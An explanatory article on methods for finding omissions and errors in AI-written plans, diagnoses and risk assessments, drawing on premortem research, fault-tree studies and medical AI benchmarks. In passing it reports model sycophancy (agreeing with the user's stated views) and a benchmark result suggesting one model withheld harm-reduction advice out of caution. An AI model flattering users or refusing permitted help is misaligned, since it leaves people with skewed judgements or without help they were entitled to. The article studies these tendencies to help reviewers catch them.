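# Finding the errors and missed failure modes in AI-written plans, diagnoses and risk assessments

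## What failure-mode elicitation is and where its methods come from

Failure-mode elicitation means asking a person or a model, by a set procedure, to name the ways a draft can fail. A failure mode is one specific way in which a plan, a system or a conclusion can go wrong. For example, a backup pump might run off the same fuse as the main one, or chest pain that looks like indigestion might come from the heart. Engineers and project managers developed most of these procedures to use on each other. The procedures now have a new use because large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, draft plans, diagnoses and risk assessments, and it is hard to tell from a fluent draft what is missing.

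In July 2025, the psychologist Thomas Hills asked ChatGPT about the "too much choice" effect, the idea that people who face more options often choose nothing, or like what they choose less. The answer explained the effect, gave reasons for it, cited supporting evidence and advised on how to avoid it. It did not mention a large meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) that put the average effect across 50 experiments at "virtually zero". A shopkeeper planning to halve a product range could have copied the advice into the plan without learning that the effect was disputed. When Hills then asked "could you be wrong?", ChatGPT immediately described the controversy (Hills, 2025, *Could you be wrong*).

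The example used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that OpenAI has long since replaced as its flagship. Hills got comparable results from three other companies' models, and more than ten repeats of each conversation gave similar results. Still, he offers this as a demonstration, and a neutral follow-up such as "tell me more" might have brought out the same meta-analysis. The example does show that the model could produce the missing evidence but didn't do so when first asked.

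### What a question can fix

Plans, diagnoses and risk assessments fail in different places. A plan sets out steps, usually with the unstated claim that they will reach a goal. A diagnosis names a cause for a set of findings, whether in a patient or a crashed server. A risk assessment lists what could go wrong, with some judgement of how likely and how bad each item is. All three are prone to omission errors, where the draft leaves out a needed step, test, hazard or warning.

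Omissions are dangerous partly because many of them lead to latent failures, faults that disrupt nothing at first and show up only later, through their consequences. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an example at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. Its designers had not physically separated the electrical cables that controlled its safety systems, so a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems, which were supposed to be independent.

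A model may leave something out or get it wrong for three reasons, each of which needs a different remedy.

Bias is error in a consistent direction. One form is anchoring, which is giving too much weight to the first value, label or suggestion encountered. Another is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user's stated views. A third, seen in diagnosis, is premature closure, which is accepting an answer before checking the alternatives.

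A run is one independent generation of an answer by a model, and noise is variation between runs. For example, the same request sent twice can produce one plan with an evacuation step and one without.

Missing knowledge is the simplest of the three. Neither the model nor the request contains a needed fact, such as last night's staffing on a particular ward or the load rating of a particular beam.

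A rough way to tell them apart is to send the same request ten times in fresh conversations. If the evacuation step appears in six of the ten plans, its absence from the other four is noise. If it appears in none of them but does appear when someone asks what is missing, the model is consistently biased toward leaving it out. If no wording of the request produces it and only the site drawings show that it is needed, the model lacked the knowledge. Real cases will be messier, and one draft can have all three problems.

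A question works best on the consistent lean. Hills's explanation is that a language model responds to the cues in front of it, and a standard request cues the popular, frequently repeated material. The model can also only evaluate what someone has already put into words. Once the draft is in the conversation, a question about its faults makes a different part of the model's training relevant. (To say that a model "knows" something means no more here than that some prompt would get it to produce it.)

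Noise needs a different remedy, which is to collect several answers and compare or combine them, since a second answer alone is just another sample from the same distribution. Asking a question between answers can help, at least in people. Hills describes an experiment by Herzog and Hertwig in which participants answered a factual question, considered how they might be wrong, and then answered again. Combining the two answers improved accuracy roughly ten times as much as when people simply answered twice.

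Asking a model whether it could be wrong does very little when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Another of Hills's examples shows about the best result to expect. He borrowed a test question about a disorder of the "Glianorex", an organ that Griot and colleagues had invented to see whether models would admit ignorance. ChatGPT picked the most likely patient and justified the choice by analogy with real medicine. When asked whether it could be wrong, it replied that the disorder appeared to be hypothetical or fictional. That reply is better than a confident answer, but if the disorder had been real and unpublished, further questions could not have produced the figures on who gets it. A prompt that insists on reasons for failure will also tend to get some, even if the model has no basis for them.

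### Readers don't notice what is missing

These methods may not matter if a competent reader can notice a missing failure mode unaided. The classic test of this used a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to sort the things that could go wrong into branches, for a car that won't start. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) varied the tree's structure to see whether people's estimates would change with it.

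Their full tree had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine, mischief) and a seventh box for all other problems. Ninety-three college students saw this tree, and two smaller groups saw one with three of the branches removed. The researchers told everyone that the categories probably didn't cover all possibilities. Each student then divided 100 delayed trips among the boxes they saw. A student who noticed the missing branches would have added their share to "all other problems". The researchers repeated the test on professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, and Slovic and colleagues give the results for both.

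| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches missing | People | Share given to "all other" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The last column comes from similar people who saw the full tree. Students with the full tree assigned 7.8% to "all other", so the first pruned group should have added 39 points to that box, but they added about six. They gave the rest to the branches they could see, raising the battery's share, for example, from 26% to 43%.

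Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students. The averages suggest the mechanics were slightly more sensitive than that, since they moved about 15 of the 38 points they should have moved. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one, so the difference is weak evidence. Either way, the professional mechanics did not allow enough for the starting system.

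In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. For readers of risk assessments, this is the more worrying result because it suggests that listing fewer hazards makes the whole undertaking seem safer.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees*, tested three explanations for this. People might fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust that whoever drew the tree had a reason to leave things out. They found that the first was the broad problem, and that uncertainty about categories added to it in some cases. Psychologists call the first problem availability. People judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and a missing branch brings none to mind.

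Someone reading an AI-written risk assessment is in the same position as the pruned-tree groups, but usually isn't warned that the list is incomplete. Even with the warning, the students didn't do much better. Readers seem to need a procedure that shows them the missing material, either by using a fixed list of categories, as engineers' hazard tables do, or by changing the question.

### Considering the opposite

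The simplest way to change the question is to ask for the other side. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed that several biases in social judgement share one cause, which is that people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They credit the observation to Francis Bacon. If they were right, getting people to consider the opposite should reduce these biases.

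They tried it in two experiments. One studied how people take in new evidence on a social issue they already have a view on, and the other studied how people test a first impression of someone's personality. In both, considering the opposite did more to correct the bias than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. This is useful to remember when writing prompts, because "What would you think if this had come out the other way?" gives a person a specific task, whereas "Be objective" leaves them to work out how to do that.

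Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer applied the method to anchoring in 2000. They theorized that an anchor works by bringing to mind information that fits it, so someone shown a high price for a used car thinks of the car's good points. Listing arguments against the anchor should bring the other information to mind. In a real-world setting with expert participants, this reduced the anchor's effect but didn't remove it. In their second study, the two effects were additive, meaning that the anchor still shifted estimates while the counter-arguments shifted them the other way. It is therefore better not to give an anchor at all when there is a choice.

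These experiments measured how far a judgement moved, not whether people could find a specific flaw in a specific plan. A different line of work studied that question.

### Prospective hindsight and the 30 per cent

Prospective hindsight means imagining that a future event has already happened and then explaining it. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington studied it in 1989. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the method in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), where he wrote that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Nearly everyone who recommends the technique repeats this number from the 1989 work, usually citing Klein's article.

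*The premortem*, an online chapter on the method, compares Klein's sentence with the research behind it, which does not support the word "correctly". Mitchell and colleagues found that people produced about 30 per cent more reasons when they imagined that an event had certainly occurred than when they considered that it might occur, but they did not assess whether the reasons were good. Management teaching sometimes departs further from the research by attributing the 30 per cent increase to imagining what *could* go wrong, which is close to the condition that produced fewer reasons.

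Listing 30 per cent more reasons for failure can make a review better or worse, depending on whether the extra reasons are real faults. Recall is the share of real faults that a review finds, and precision is the share of reported faults that are real. Suppose a plan has ten real faults and a team lists ten reasons for failure, six of them real. Recall and precision are both 60 per cent. If prospective hindsight adds three real reasons, recall rises to 90 per cent. If it adds three fanciful ones, recall stays at 60 per cent and precision falls to 46 per cent.

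### The premortem

Klein turned prospective hindsight into a group exercise, the premortem. Participants assume that the plan has already failed and explain why, instead of asking what might go wrong, as they would in an ordinary critique. The steps below are Klein's, with practical details from Patty McDermott of the American research organisation MITRE, who learned the method from him and says it can be done in half an hour.

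1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. McDermott likes to bring in a crystal ball that shows the failure but isn't good enough to show the cause.
3. Everyone writes down reasons for the failure, alone, including those they would normally keep back out of politeness or office politics. McDermott allows two minutes and asks for something more specific than "budget".
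4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason, and the turn goes round until the list is complete. Nobody repeats a reason already on it.
5. The project manager goes through the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

Much of this is designed to get people to speak up. McDermott describes a class in 2022 at which Klein showed the audience an agenda with oddities in it and asked for comments. Nobody spoke, but when he asked who had silently questioned it, many hands went up. Klein's own cases follow the same pattern. In a military software project, a team member who had been quiet until the premortem pointed out that the algorithms wouldn't run efficiently on laptops in the field. It turned out that the developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The exercise brought out what the team already knew, and asking a model a question about its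 draft can help in the same way.

Prompting a model for a premortem is only partly like running one with a group of people. A model has no colleagues to offend, although sycophancy may also keep it from raising some problems. A single run of one model also lacks the independent views of several people writing separately. Experiments on models are needed to show whether premortem prompts work on them.

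The experiments on people are few, and most of them measured confidence. In *The premortem*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins gave 178 university students a plan for a campus lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak and had them evaluate it under one of five conditions. Confidence in the plan fell about twice as far after a premortem as after a list of pros and cons or of cons alone. Confidence also recovered most in the premortem group once the students had thought of solutions. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) reports a similar drop with 53 students and a university's plan for a password reset. Imagining that the plan had succeeded, or doing an unrelated task, lowered confidence less. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference between people who did the exercise alone and those who did it in groups, though a sample that small could easily miss one.

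A drop in confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident in the plan. A technique that made people less confident in every plan, sound or not, would do equally well on this measure.

Gallop and Bischoff's 2016 experiment, described in *The premortem*, is much closer to what a reviewer wants to know. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes for the same project, which was to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had only had a contact fuse. Senior faculty members then scored the results without knowing which technique a team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed better changes to the plan. They also caught more of the "black swans", the hard-to-predict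 risks that planners had missed in the historical project behind the scenario. That last measure could be checked against known answers, which is rare in this literature. The main reservation is that the experiment was small, with at most 25 teams.

There is also some field evidence. EFCOG, a group of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and strongly favoured the method, though these were users judging their own practice.

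Two studies found limits to premortems. Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, reports that people doing a premortem become less overconfident but blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, rather than on their own skill or effort. Their lists of failure modes can therefore underrepresent the faults that the planner could fix. Listing failure modes also does not ensure that people change the plan. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams at the start of a year-long project. The teams named an average of 17.8 reasons for failure, prominently the complexity of their games, and nearly as many remedies, but few teams scaled back their designs.

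### The order of work

Before the AI writes a draft, the reviewer needs to know which errors to expect and to frame the request so that it doesn't give the model an anchor or an opinion to agree with. Once the draft exists, the easiest step is a self-challenge prompt, which tells the model to argue against its own answer or look for faults in it. Hills's question and a premortem prompt are both examples.

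Such prompts still depend on what comes to mind, so the reviewer then checks against a fixed scheme, going through a plan step by step or using a hazard table for a system. Other reviewers come next, because they may know or notice different things. They can be further runs, different models, or critics (models or people whose task is to find faults in someone else's draft). Then somebody has to decide what to change, and the game developers stalled at this step.

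The remaining step is to test whether the review helped. One method is to plant errors, known as seeded faults, in test cases and count how many the review catches. Another is to run the review on answers known to be right or wrong and measure two rates. The correction rate is the share of wrong answers that the review corrects, and the spoiling rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Spoiled answers are easy to forget, and they can cancel most of the gain from corrections. If a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, and a review corrects 10 of the 20 wrong answers but spoils 8 of the 80 right ones, the correction rate is 50 per cent and the spoiling rate only 10 per cent, yet the net gain is just two answers.

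## The errors to expect in AI diagnoses, plans and risk assessments

A reviewer who knows the common errors can look for them instead of waiting for something in a fluent draft to seem wrong. Most measurements of these errors come from medicine, where specialists can agree on an answer and score a model against it. There is less evidence on plans and risk assessments, and some errors there are well described but have no reliable estimate of how often they occur.

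### Settling on the typical case

A language model learns which diagnoses usually accompany which symptoms. This works until a case looks typical except for one detail that changes the diagnosis. Psychologists call the tendency to stay with a familiar solution the Einstellung effect. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this effect with 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases.

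In one pair, a 22-year-old man has sudden, knife-like chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast heartbeat and low oxygen. Someone in his family has had a collapsed lung. In the first version, he has had one himself, and the correct diagnosis is another collapsed lung. In the second version, the only change is that he has had a deep vein thrombosis instead. This is a clot that can travel to the lungs, so the correct diagnosis becomes pulmonary embolism. The baseline model diagnosed a collapsed lung both times.

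To make the pairs, Chen and colleagues started from an existing dataset of patient records and kept those in which the right disease and its closest rival were almost equally probable. A language model then found the detail that separated the two diseases and replaced it with one that pointed to the rival. The original version is the control case and the edited version is the trap case. The main measure, the bias trap rate, counts only pairs in which the model solved the control:

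bias trap rate = (pairs where the model gives the control's diagnosis to both cases) ÷ (pairs where it diagnoses the control correctly)

GPT-5 solved the control in 54.3% of pairs and had a trap rate of 51.9%. Out of 1,000 pairs, then, it solved about 543 controls. In about 282 of those pairs, it repeated the control's diagnosis for the trap. It solved the trap in 158, and in the remaining 100 or so it gave a different wrong diagnosis, which doesn't count as falling into the trap.

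| System | Solved the control | Then repeated the diagnosis (trap rate) | Then solved the trap | Then gave a third diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 60.9% | 20.5% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 51.9% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 43.0% | 29.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 43.5% | 29.5% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-32B with evidence checking | 55.5% | 38.3% | 35.9% | 25.7% |
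| The same, with stored practice cases | 69.5% | 33.8% | 34.8% | 31.4% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published share of pairs that each system got right in both versions. They help test Chen and colleagues' conclusion that stronger models have stronger expectations, which makes them harder to budge. The table only partly supports this conclusion. GPT-5 fell into the trap more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the two solved the same share of traps and differed in the wrong answers they gave. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on both counts.

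It is a hard test. A coin tossed between the two candidate diseases would get both versions right in 25% of pairs, and GPT-5, the best of the unaided models, managed 15.8%. (The coin has the unfair advantage of knowing which two diseases to choose between.)

GPT-5 also sorted a sample of errors by type, with human experts checking some of the labels. In about 35% of GPT-5's own errors, its written reasoning never mentioned the changed detail. In 43% it mentioned the detail but gave it too little weight, and in 22% it explained it away. A reviewer can quickly catch an unmentioned detail by listing the findings in the case and crossing off those that appear in the draft. A detail that the draft explains away is harder to catch because the explanation may sound convincing.

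The proposed remedy, ECR-Agent, makes a model check evidence in a fixed order. It runs on Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model.

1. The model lists five candidate diagnoses. Separately, it lists the patient's findings and marks each as present, absent or not mentioned.
2. It searches medical databases for evidence that would tell the candidates apart, and records whether each item matches or conflicts with the findings.
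3. For each candidate, it works out what else should be there if that diagnosis were true. It rereads the case for anything missing and records a penalty if the item still doesn't turn up.
4. It scores each candidate by its matches minus its conflicts and penalties, each with a weight. It then chooses a diagnosis from the scores, its first impression and similar past cases.

The past cases come from a training stage in which the agent worked through 853 practice cases, at most 20 per disease. When it got one wrong, GPT-5 gave it feedback for up to three rounds. The agent stored the reasoning that led to a right answer. None of the unaided models had any practice cases, so the headline comparison unfairly favors the agent.

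The experiment that left out the practice cases is more informative. Evidence checking alone raised the share of traps solved from 29.5% to 35.9%. Adding the practice cases made the agent much more accurate on the controls, but the share of traps solved fell slightly, to 34.8%. Practice seems to have mostly helped the agent recognise these 49 diseases, while evidence checking helped it solve the traps. The comparison is rough, since a system that solves more controls probably faces harder traps. With or without the practice cases, the agent still got about two-thirds of the traps wrong.

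The cases are machine-written and read unnaturally. The young man describes his pain as "heartbreaking" and rates its "location precision" 2 out of 10. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 voted on whether each trap pointed to the new disease, and Chen and colleagues then tested the same three models on the pairs that passed. Four physicians checked 1,500 pairs and found 96.1% valid, which rules out many blatant mistakes. But each case has a single correct label, which suits an exam better than hospital practice. The agent's audit of the young man's case treats the old clot as ruling out a collapsed lung, which it doesn't, and a doctor would order a scan before choosing a diagnosis. The trap rates are good evidence that models under-react to a decisive detail, but they don't estimate how often a model misdiagnoses real patients.

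The same error can occur in a software incident. Suppose a web service goes down minutes after a new release, and the logs contain one line about an expired security certificate. Releases cause many outages, so a model may well blame the release and propose undoing it, which would leave the service down. Reviewers should not assume that models fall for such traps as often in server logs as in medical cases, but they can make a similar check by looking for the detail that doesn't fit the usual explanation and seeing whether the draft accounts for it.

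### Following a confident hint

The person asking can also introduce misleading material. Nicholas Dietrich and colleagues at the University of Toronto gave ten models 400 questions in the style of radiology board exams, half of them with images. Their paper appeared in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, and the Radiological Society of North America gives the results in its article *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*.

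Each question had one correct answer and three wrong ones. The researchers asked it plainly, then repeated it with different misleading additions.

| Addition to the question | Accuracy, text only | Accuracy, with images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| A striking but misleading fact | 80.4% | 19.9% |
| A suggestion that the more sophisticated answer is better | 74.7% | 15.1% |
| A confident, expert-sounding statement | 63.7% | 14.6% |

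On the image questions, the models scored well below the 25% expected from blind guessing, so the additions must have steered them towards particular wrong answers rather than just confusing them. A reviewer should be especially wary of an AI's reading of a scan when the request included someone's opinion of it.

The researchers tried two defences. Telling the model to identify and disregard misleading cues before answering raised accuracy by 5.6 points on text questions and 15.8 points on image questions. Showing it one example of a biased prompt that led to a wrong answer raised accuracy by 4.0 points on text and 24.9 on images. If these gains are averages over the three additions, which lowered accuracy by about 12 points on text and 43 on images, then the better defence for each question type recovered roughly half the loss. Leaving the hint out of the request avoids the loss altogether,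 though a patient who arrives with a diagnosis in mind may still supply a hint.

These were exam questions with planted hints, so the results measure how much a hint can sway a model's answers, but not how often radiologists write such hints.

### Closing the case too early

Premature closure can happen without a hint from outside. In *Modeling Cognitive and Implicit Biases in Multi-Agent Medical Systems for Clinical Diagnoses*, Hassan, Liu and colleagues tested which biases reduce accuracy the most. They simulated consultations in which copies of GPT-4.1 played the patient, the doctor, a specialist and the source of test results. In the doctor's prompt, they described one of 22 cognitive biases and said that it affected the doctor's behaviour.

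The bias that lowered accuracy most depended on the source of the cases. Premature closure had the largest effect on cases from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, where accuracy fell from 80% to 48%. It lowered accuracy by only 8 percentage points on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The bandwagon effect, the tendency to go along with what others believe, lowered accuracy most on the journal's cases, from 52% to 24%, and by 12 points on MedQA.

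Each figure rests on 25 cases, so one case is worth four percentage points and the 32-point drop means eight more wrong diagnoses. All 22 biases lowered accuracy on both sets, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because every comparison within a set uses the same 25 baseline cases. If the unbiased doctor had a lucky run on those cases, every bias would look harmful. The exact ranking therefore deserves little weight. The researchers told the model to be biased, so they measured how much a bias lowers accuracy once it is present, not how often it occurs unprompted.

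A long list of alternative diagnoses doesn't show that the model took them seriously. With the premature-closure instruction, the doctor considered an average of 6.2 diagnoses per MedQA case, compared with 5.9 without it. On the journal's cases, the average was 8.2 both times. In a transcript from the overconfidence condition, the doctor asks whether the patient's muscle weakness improves after rest. When the patient says yes, the doctor assumes myasthenia gravis, a disorder of the signals between nerves and muscles. A reviewer can ask which finding ruled out each alternative. If the draft gives none, the model probably didn't consider the alternatives seriously.

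### Leaving out what matters

A doctor usually needs to know what to do as well as what is wrong. For *First, do NOHARM* (2025), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues took 100 questions that primary care physicians had sent to specialists at Stanford, changed them to protect the patients, and listed plausible actions for each, 4,249 in all. Three physicians rated every action. A model could err by recommending a harmful action or leaving out a needed one.

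The researchers tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, and their share was higher in the weaker models.

Wu and colleagues also scored a response that recommends nothing. It had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, and every system did better. Only those cases called for an action whose omission could cause severe harm, so a model that made severe errors in 24.6% of all cases, most of them omissions, probably missed a crucial action in about half of the cases that had one.

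Strict grading inflates the omission count somewhat, because the automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a generalist might not expect a consultant to spell out. The severe errors are harder to dismiss, since an action counted as severe only if all three physicians had rated it severe.

Prompting for completeness improved the general models but made the clinical tools worse. Wu and colleagues suspect that the tools' makers had already tuned the hidden instructions for completeness. All the models also did worse when the researchers made changes that specialists considered irrelevant, such as adding an item to the medical history, so a plan can omit a needed action for no medical reason.

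Readers then leave out more actions when they use the AI's advice. In a trial with 101 physicians, access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but the physicians often left out appropriate actions that the model had suggested. If they had adopted everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the model's advice.

Different models also leave out different things. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of omissions in medical answers, scores the harm from each omission from 0 to 4. GPT-5.2 scored 0 on five of the ten scenarios labelled "golden hour", a term for emergencies where quick treatment matters most. On one scenario about harm reduction, it averaged 3.2 over five answers, while Claude Opus averaged 0. Harm reduction means helping people do risky things more safely, so GPT-5.2 may have withheld advice out of caution. The scores alone can't confirm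 this, but if it's true, asking another model might help more than asking GPT-5.2 to be more thorough.

### Numbers and commitments without support

Plans contain errors that diagnoses rarely do, because a plan has to specify quantities and designs. In *Trust at Your Own Peril*, Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025) had language models write parts of a systems-engineering document that sets out what a new system must do, then compared the results with a version by human experts. When the prompts were good, text-comparison software couldn't tell the two apart. But when the researchers read the AI text closely, they found serious faults, which they called premature requirements definition, unsubstantiated numerical estimates and a propensity to overspecify.

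A draft plan for a drone that searches for people after a flood might require 45 minutes of flight time before anyone has asked how far away the search areas are. It might price each drone at $18,000 without a quotation or calculation. It might name a particular thermal camera when, at this stage, it only needs to require a way to find people at night.

A likely explanation is that finished engineering documents contain exact requirements because somebody did the analysis first. A model trained on such documents can reproduce their form without the analysis. The result looks more complete than an early draft with blanks, but it is more dangerous. A blank prompts somebody to work out the flight time, whereas reviewers who read "45 minutes" anchor on it, and later counter-arguments may not fully correct for that. A reviewer who intends to make an independent estimate should do so before reading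 the draft's figure. For numbers the reviewer doesn't plan to estimate, it is enough to ask what calculation or source each one came from.

Topcu and colleagues used one benchmark document and note that newer models had already replaced the ones they tested. Their study is useful for knowing what to look for, but it can't establish how common these faults are in plans from current models.

### No condition for giving up

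Many good plans include a condition for abandoning them. A hospital that moves its patient records to a new system over a weekend might decide in advance to go back to the old one if the transfer isn't 90% complete by noon on Sunday. Without such a rule, the staff have to make the decision when they are tired and have already spent a day and a half on the work.

Chen and Qu (2026), in *InvestPhilBench*, tested whether models could reproduce the decision procedures of well-known investors, and named one error "kill criterion omission". Warren Buffett's procedure, as they describe it, is a series of six gates, each with conditions for rejecting an investment. The first is whether the company lies within what he calls his circle of competence. Buffett has said that pharmaceutical companies fall outside it, so a model applying his procedure to one should reject it and stop. A model that goes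 on to discuss the share price relative to earnings makes this error, even if the discussion is good, because it covers a topic on Buffett's checklist without applying his rule for rejection.

A related error is using a term with the wrong threshold. The investor Benjamin Graham used "margin of safety" to mean a price below two-thirds of a company's net asset value, while Buffett used it to mean a price well below a cautious estimate of what the business is worth. A draft can apply Buffett's definition to a question about Graham and still sound expert. The same error can occur in a risk assessment that takes a term such as "acceptable risk" from one standard and the limit from another.

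In a preliminary test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.93 out of 1 on a composite measure of how well it reconstructed these procedures. On a stricter measure, which checks each gate separately, the leading models scored about 0.77. When they had to apply a procedure to a new scenario, the gate-by-gate score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. The gate scores also reflect other kinds of error, so they don't measure how often stop rules are missing. The models answered from memory and might do better if given the written procedure. Chen and Qu warn that the composite scores are unreliable for ranking models because different automatic judges scored different models.

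The difference between 0.93 and 0.77 shows why grading plans by general impression is risky: a fluent account of the right topics earns most of the marks. To check for this error, a reviewer can write down what result would stop the work at each main stage of the plan. If the draft doesn't specify one, somebody has to supply it.

### Too much confidence in success

An incomplete plan looks more likely to succeed than it is. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with an independent 95% chance of going right. Each step looks sound on its own, but the chance that all ten go right is only about 60%. If the plan also omits two necessary, equally reliable steps, the chance is 54%. A model that checks the steps one by one and finds nothing wrong can easily conclude that the plan has a "high likelihood of success".

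Missing hazards also lower risk estimates, as they did with the pruned fault trees, so a model that estimates risk from its own incomplete list may put it too low. The model can also state its confidence as a number, but "90% likely to succeed" is an unsupported estimate until somebody compares such predictions with results. If an agent gives itself a 90% chance of success on each of 50 tasks and completes 30, its actual success rate is 60%.

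Confidence can also make the diagnosis itself less accurate. When Hassan and colleagues told their simulated doctor to be overconfident, accuracy fell from 80% to 56% on MedQA and from 52% to 36% on the journal's cases. The reservations about small samples and role-play apply here too, and the experiment didn't test whether the model's own confidence was justified. But the transcript about muscle weakness shows how overconfidence could lead to errors, because a doctor who is sure after one answer stops collecting evidence that might have changed the diagnosis.

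### Where the errors come from

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection of documents. In instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model), it learns from examples of requests and good answers. Developers then often train it on human approval. People rank its answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and developers adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model predicts people would rank highly.

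In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether biases come from pretraining or from instruction tuning. They used two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, which differed in both pretraining and instruction data. They trained each model on its own instruction data and on the other's, three times each with different random starting conditions. Models trained on the same instruction data should have similar biases if that data caused them, whereas each model should keep its own pattern of biases on either dataset if pretraining was the cause.

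They measured 32 biases by comparing answers to prompts with and without a biasing element. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked what share of a budget to allocate, with and without first asking whether the share should be more than 74%. A score of 1 meant the strongest possible bias in the expected direction, 0 meant no bias, and −1 meant the strongest possible bias in the opposite direction.

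The models resembled each other more when they shared pretraining than when they shared instruction data. On a standard measure of how cleanly groups separate, which runs from −1 to 1, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. Even 0.104 is a weak separation, and much of the variation matched neither grouping. The same pattern also appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

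Some of the biases that Itzhak and colleagues describe as "planted in pretraining" weren't visible before instruction tuning. One was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For valid arguments, T5's belief bias score was close to zero before tuning and 0.50 after it. The researchers interpret this as tuning bringing out a tendency left by pretraining. Their results fit that interpretation, but they infer the tendency from the model's behaviour rather than observing it directly. Their models are also small and old by current standards.

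The experiment didn't test training on human approval, the most obvious possible cause of sycophancy. If the people ranking answers tend to prefer those that agree with them, a model can earn higher rankings by agreeing. To explain the radiology results, Dietrich similarly suggests that training rewards answers that follow confident phrasing, but his study didn't test this. Training on approval may also do little to discourage omissions, since people ranking answers can overlook a missing hazard as easily as the students with the pruned fault tree did.

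These causes matter to a reviewer mainly because most users can't change them. If a bias comes from pretraining, telling the model to be objective is unlikely to remove it, and switching to another version of the same base model may not help much.

### Where the comparison with human bias breaks down

The names of these errors come from research on people and can mislead when applied to models. A doctor who closes a case too early has often stopped looking, perhaps because they are tired or have a full waiting room. A model doesn't get tired, and in Hassan and colleagues' simulations it listed as many alternatives as before. Advice that works for doctors, such as considering at least three other diagnoses, may therefore lengthen a model's list without improving its decision.

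A model's bias can also run in the opposite direction to the human one. After instruction tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 on valid arguments for belief bias, the human tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. It also reversed the certainty effect, people's habit of giving extra weight to guaranteed outcomes. A reviewer who corrected for the usual human bias would have made OLMo's answers worse. It is safer to test the model being used by asking it the same question with and without the suspected cue.

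Even where a model behaves as a person would, the remedy may differ. People can't choose to forget a colleague's diagnosis, so psychologists have had to look for ways to argue against an anchor. If a model keeps no memory between conversations, the user can remove the anchor by deleting it from the request and starting a new conversation.

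## Keeping the requester's guess out of the judgement

Removing a guess from a request takes a minute or two and happens before there is a draft to review, so it takes less effort than any other correction. It is easy to do badly, because people include guesses without noticing and some guesses are worth keeping.

### Rewriting the request

Suppose the manager of a frozen-food warehouse types this:

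> Our cold store keeps warming up overnight. I'm pretty sure the compressor is dying again. It's fifteen years old and it broke down last summer. Can you confirm, and write a plan for replacing it before the weekend?

The manager may be right, but he or she has named a cause, asked for confirmation and then set a task that makes sense only if that cause is correct. A model could write an excellent replacement plan without examining the diagnosis. A neutral version of the request takes four steps.

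1. Separate observations from interpretations. "The room reached −12 °C at 3 a.m." is an observation, and "the compressor is dying" is an interpretation. Facts that favour the guess stay in, so the compressor's age and last summer's breakdown both go on the list.
2. Remove the preferred answer, along with any task that presupposes it.
3. Ask for several hypotheses before asking for a ranking. Ask for the evidence on each one too.
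4. Get the final judgement in a new conversation, with any memory feature switched off, and supply only the observations and the unranked list. Collecting the facts often takes some back-and-forth, and the guess tends to slip out along the way.

After the first three steps, the request might read:

> A warehouse cold store is set to −20 °C. Since Monday it has warmed to about −12 °C between 1 and 4 a.m. every night and recovered by 7. It holds its temperature during the day. The compressor is fifteen years old and broke down last July. A new night shift began loading at 1 a.m. on Monday. List at least five possible causes. For each, give the facts that fit, the facts that don't, and a check that would tell it apart from the others. Don't rank them yet.

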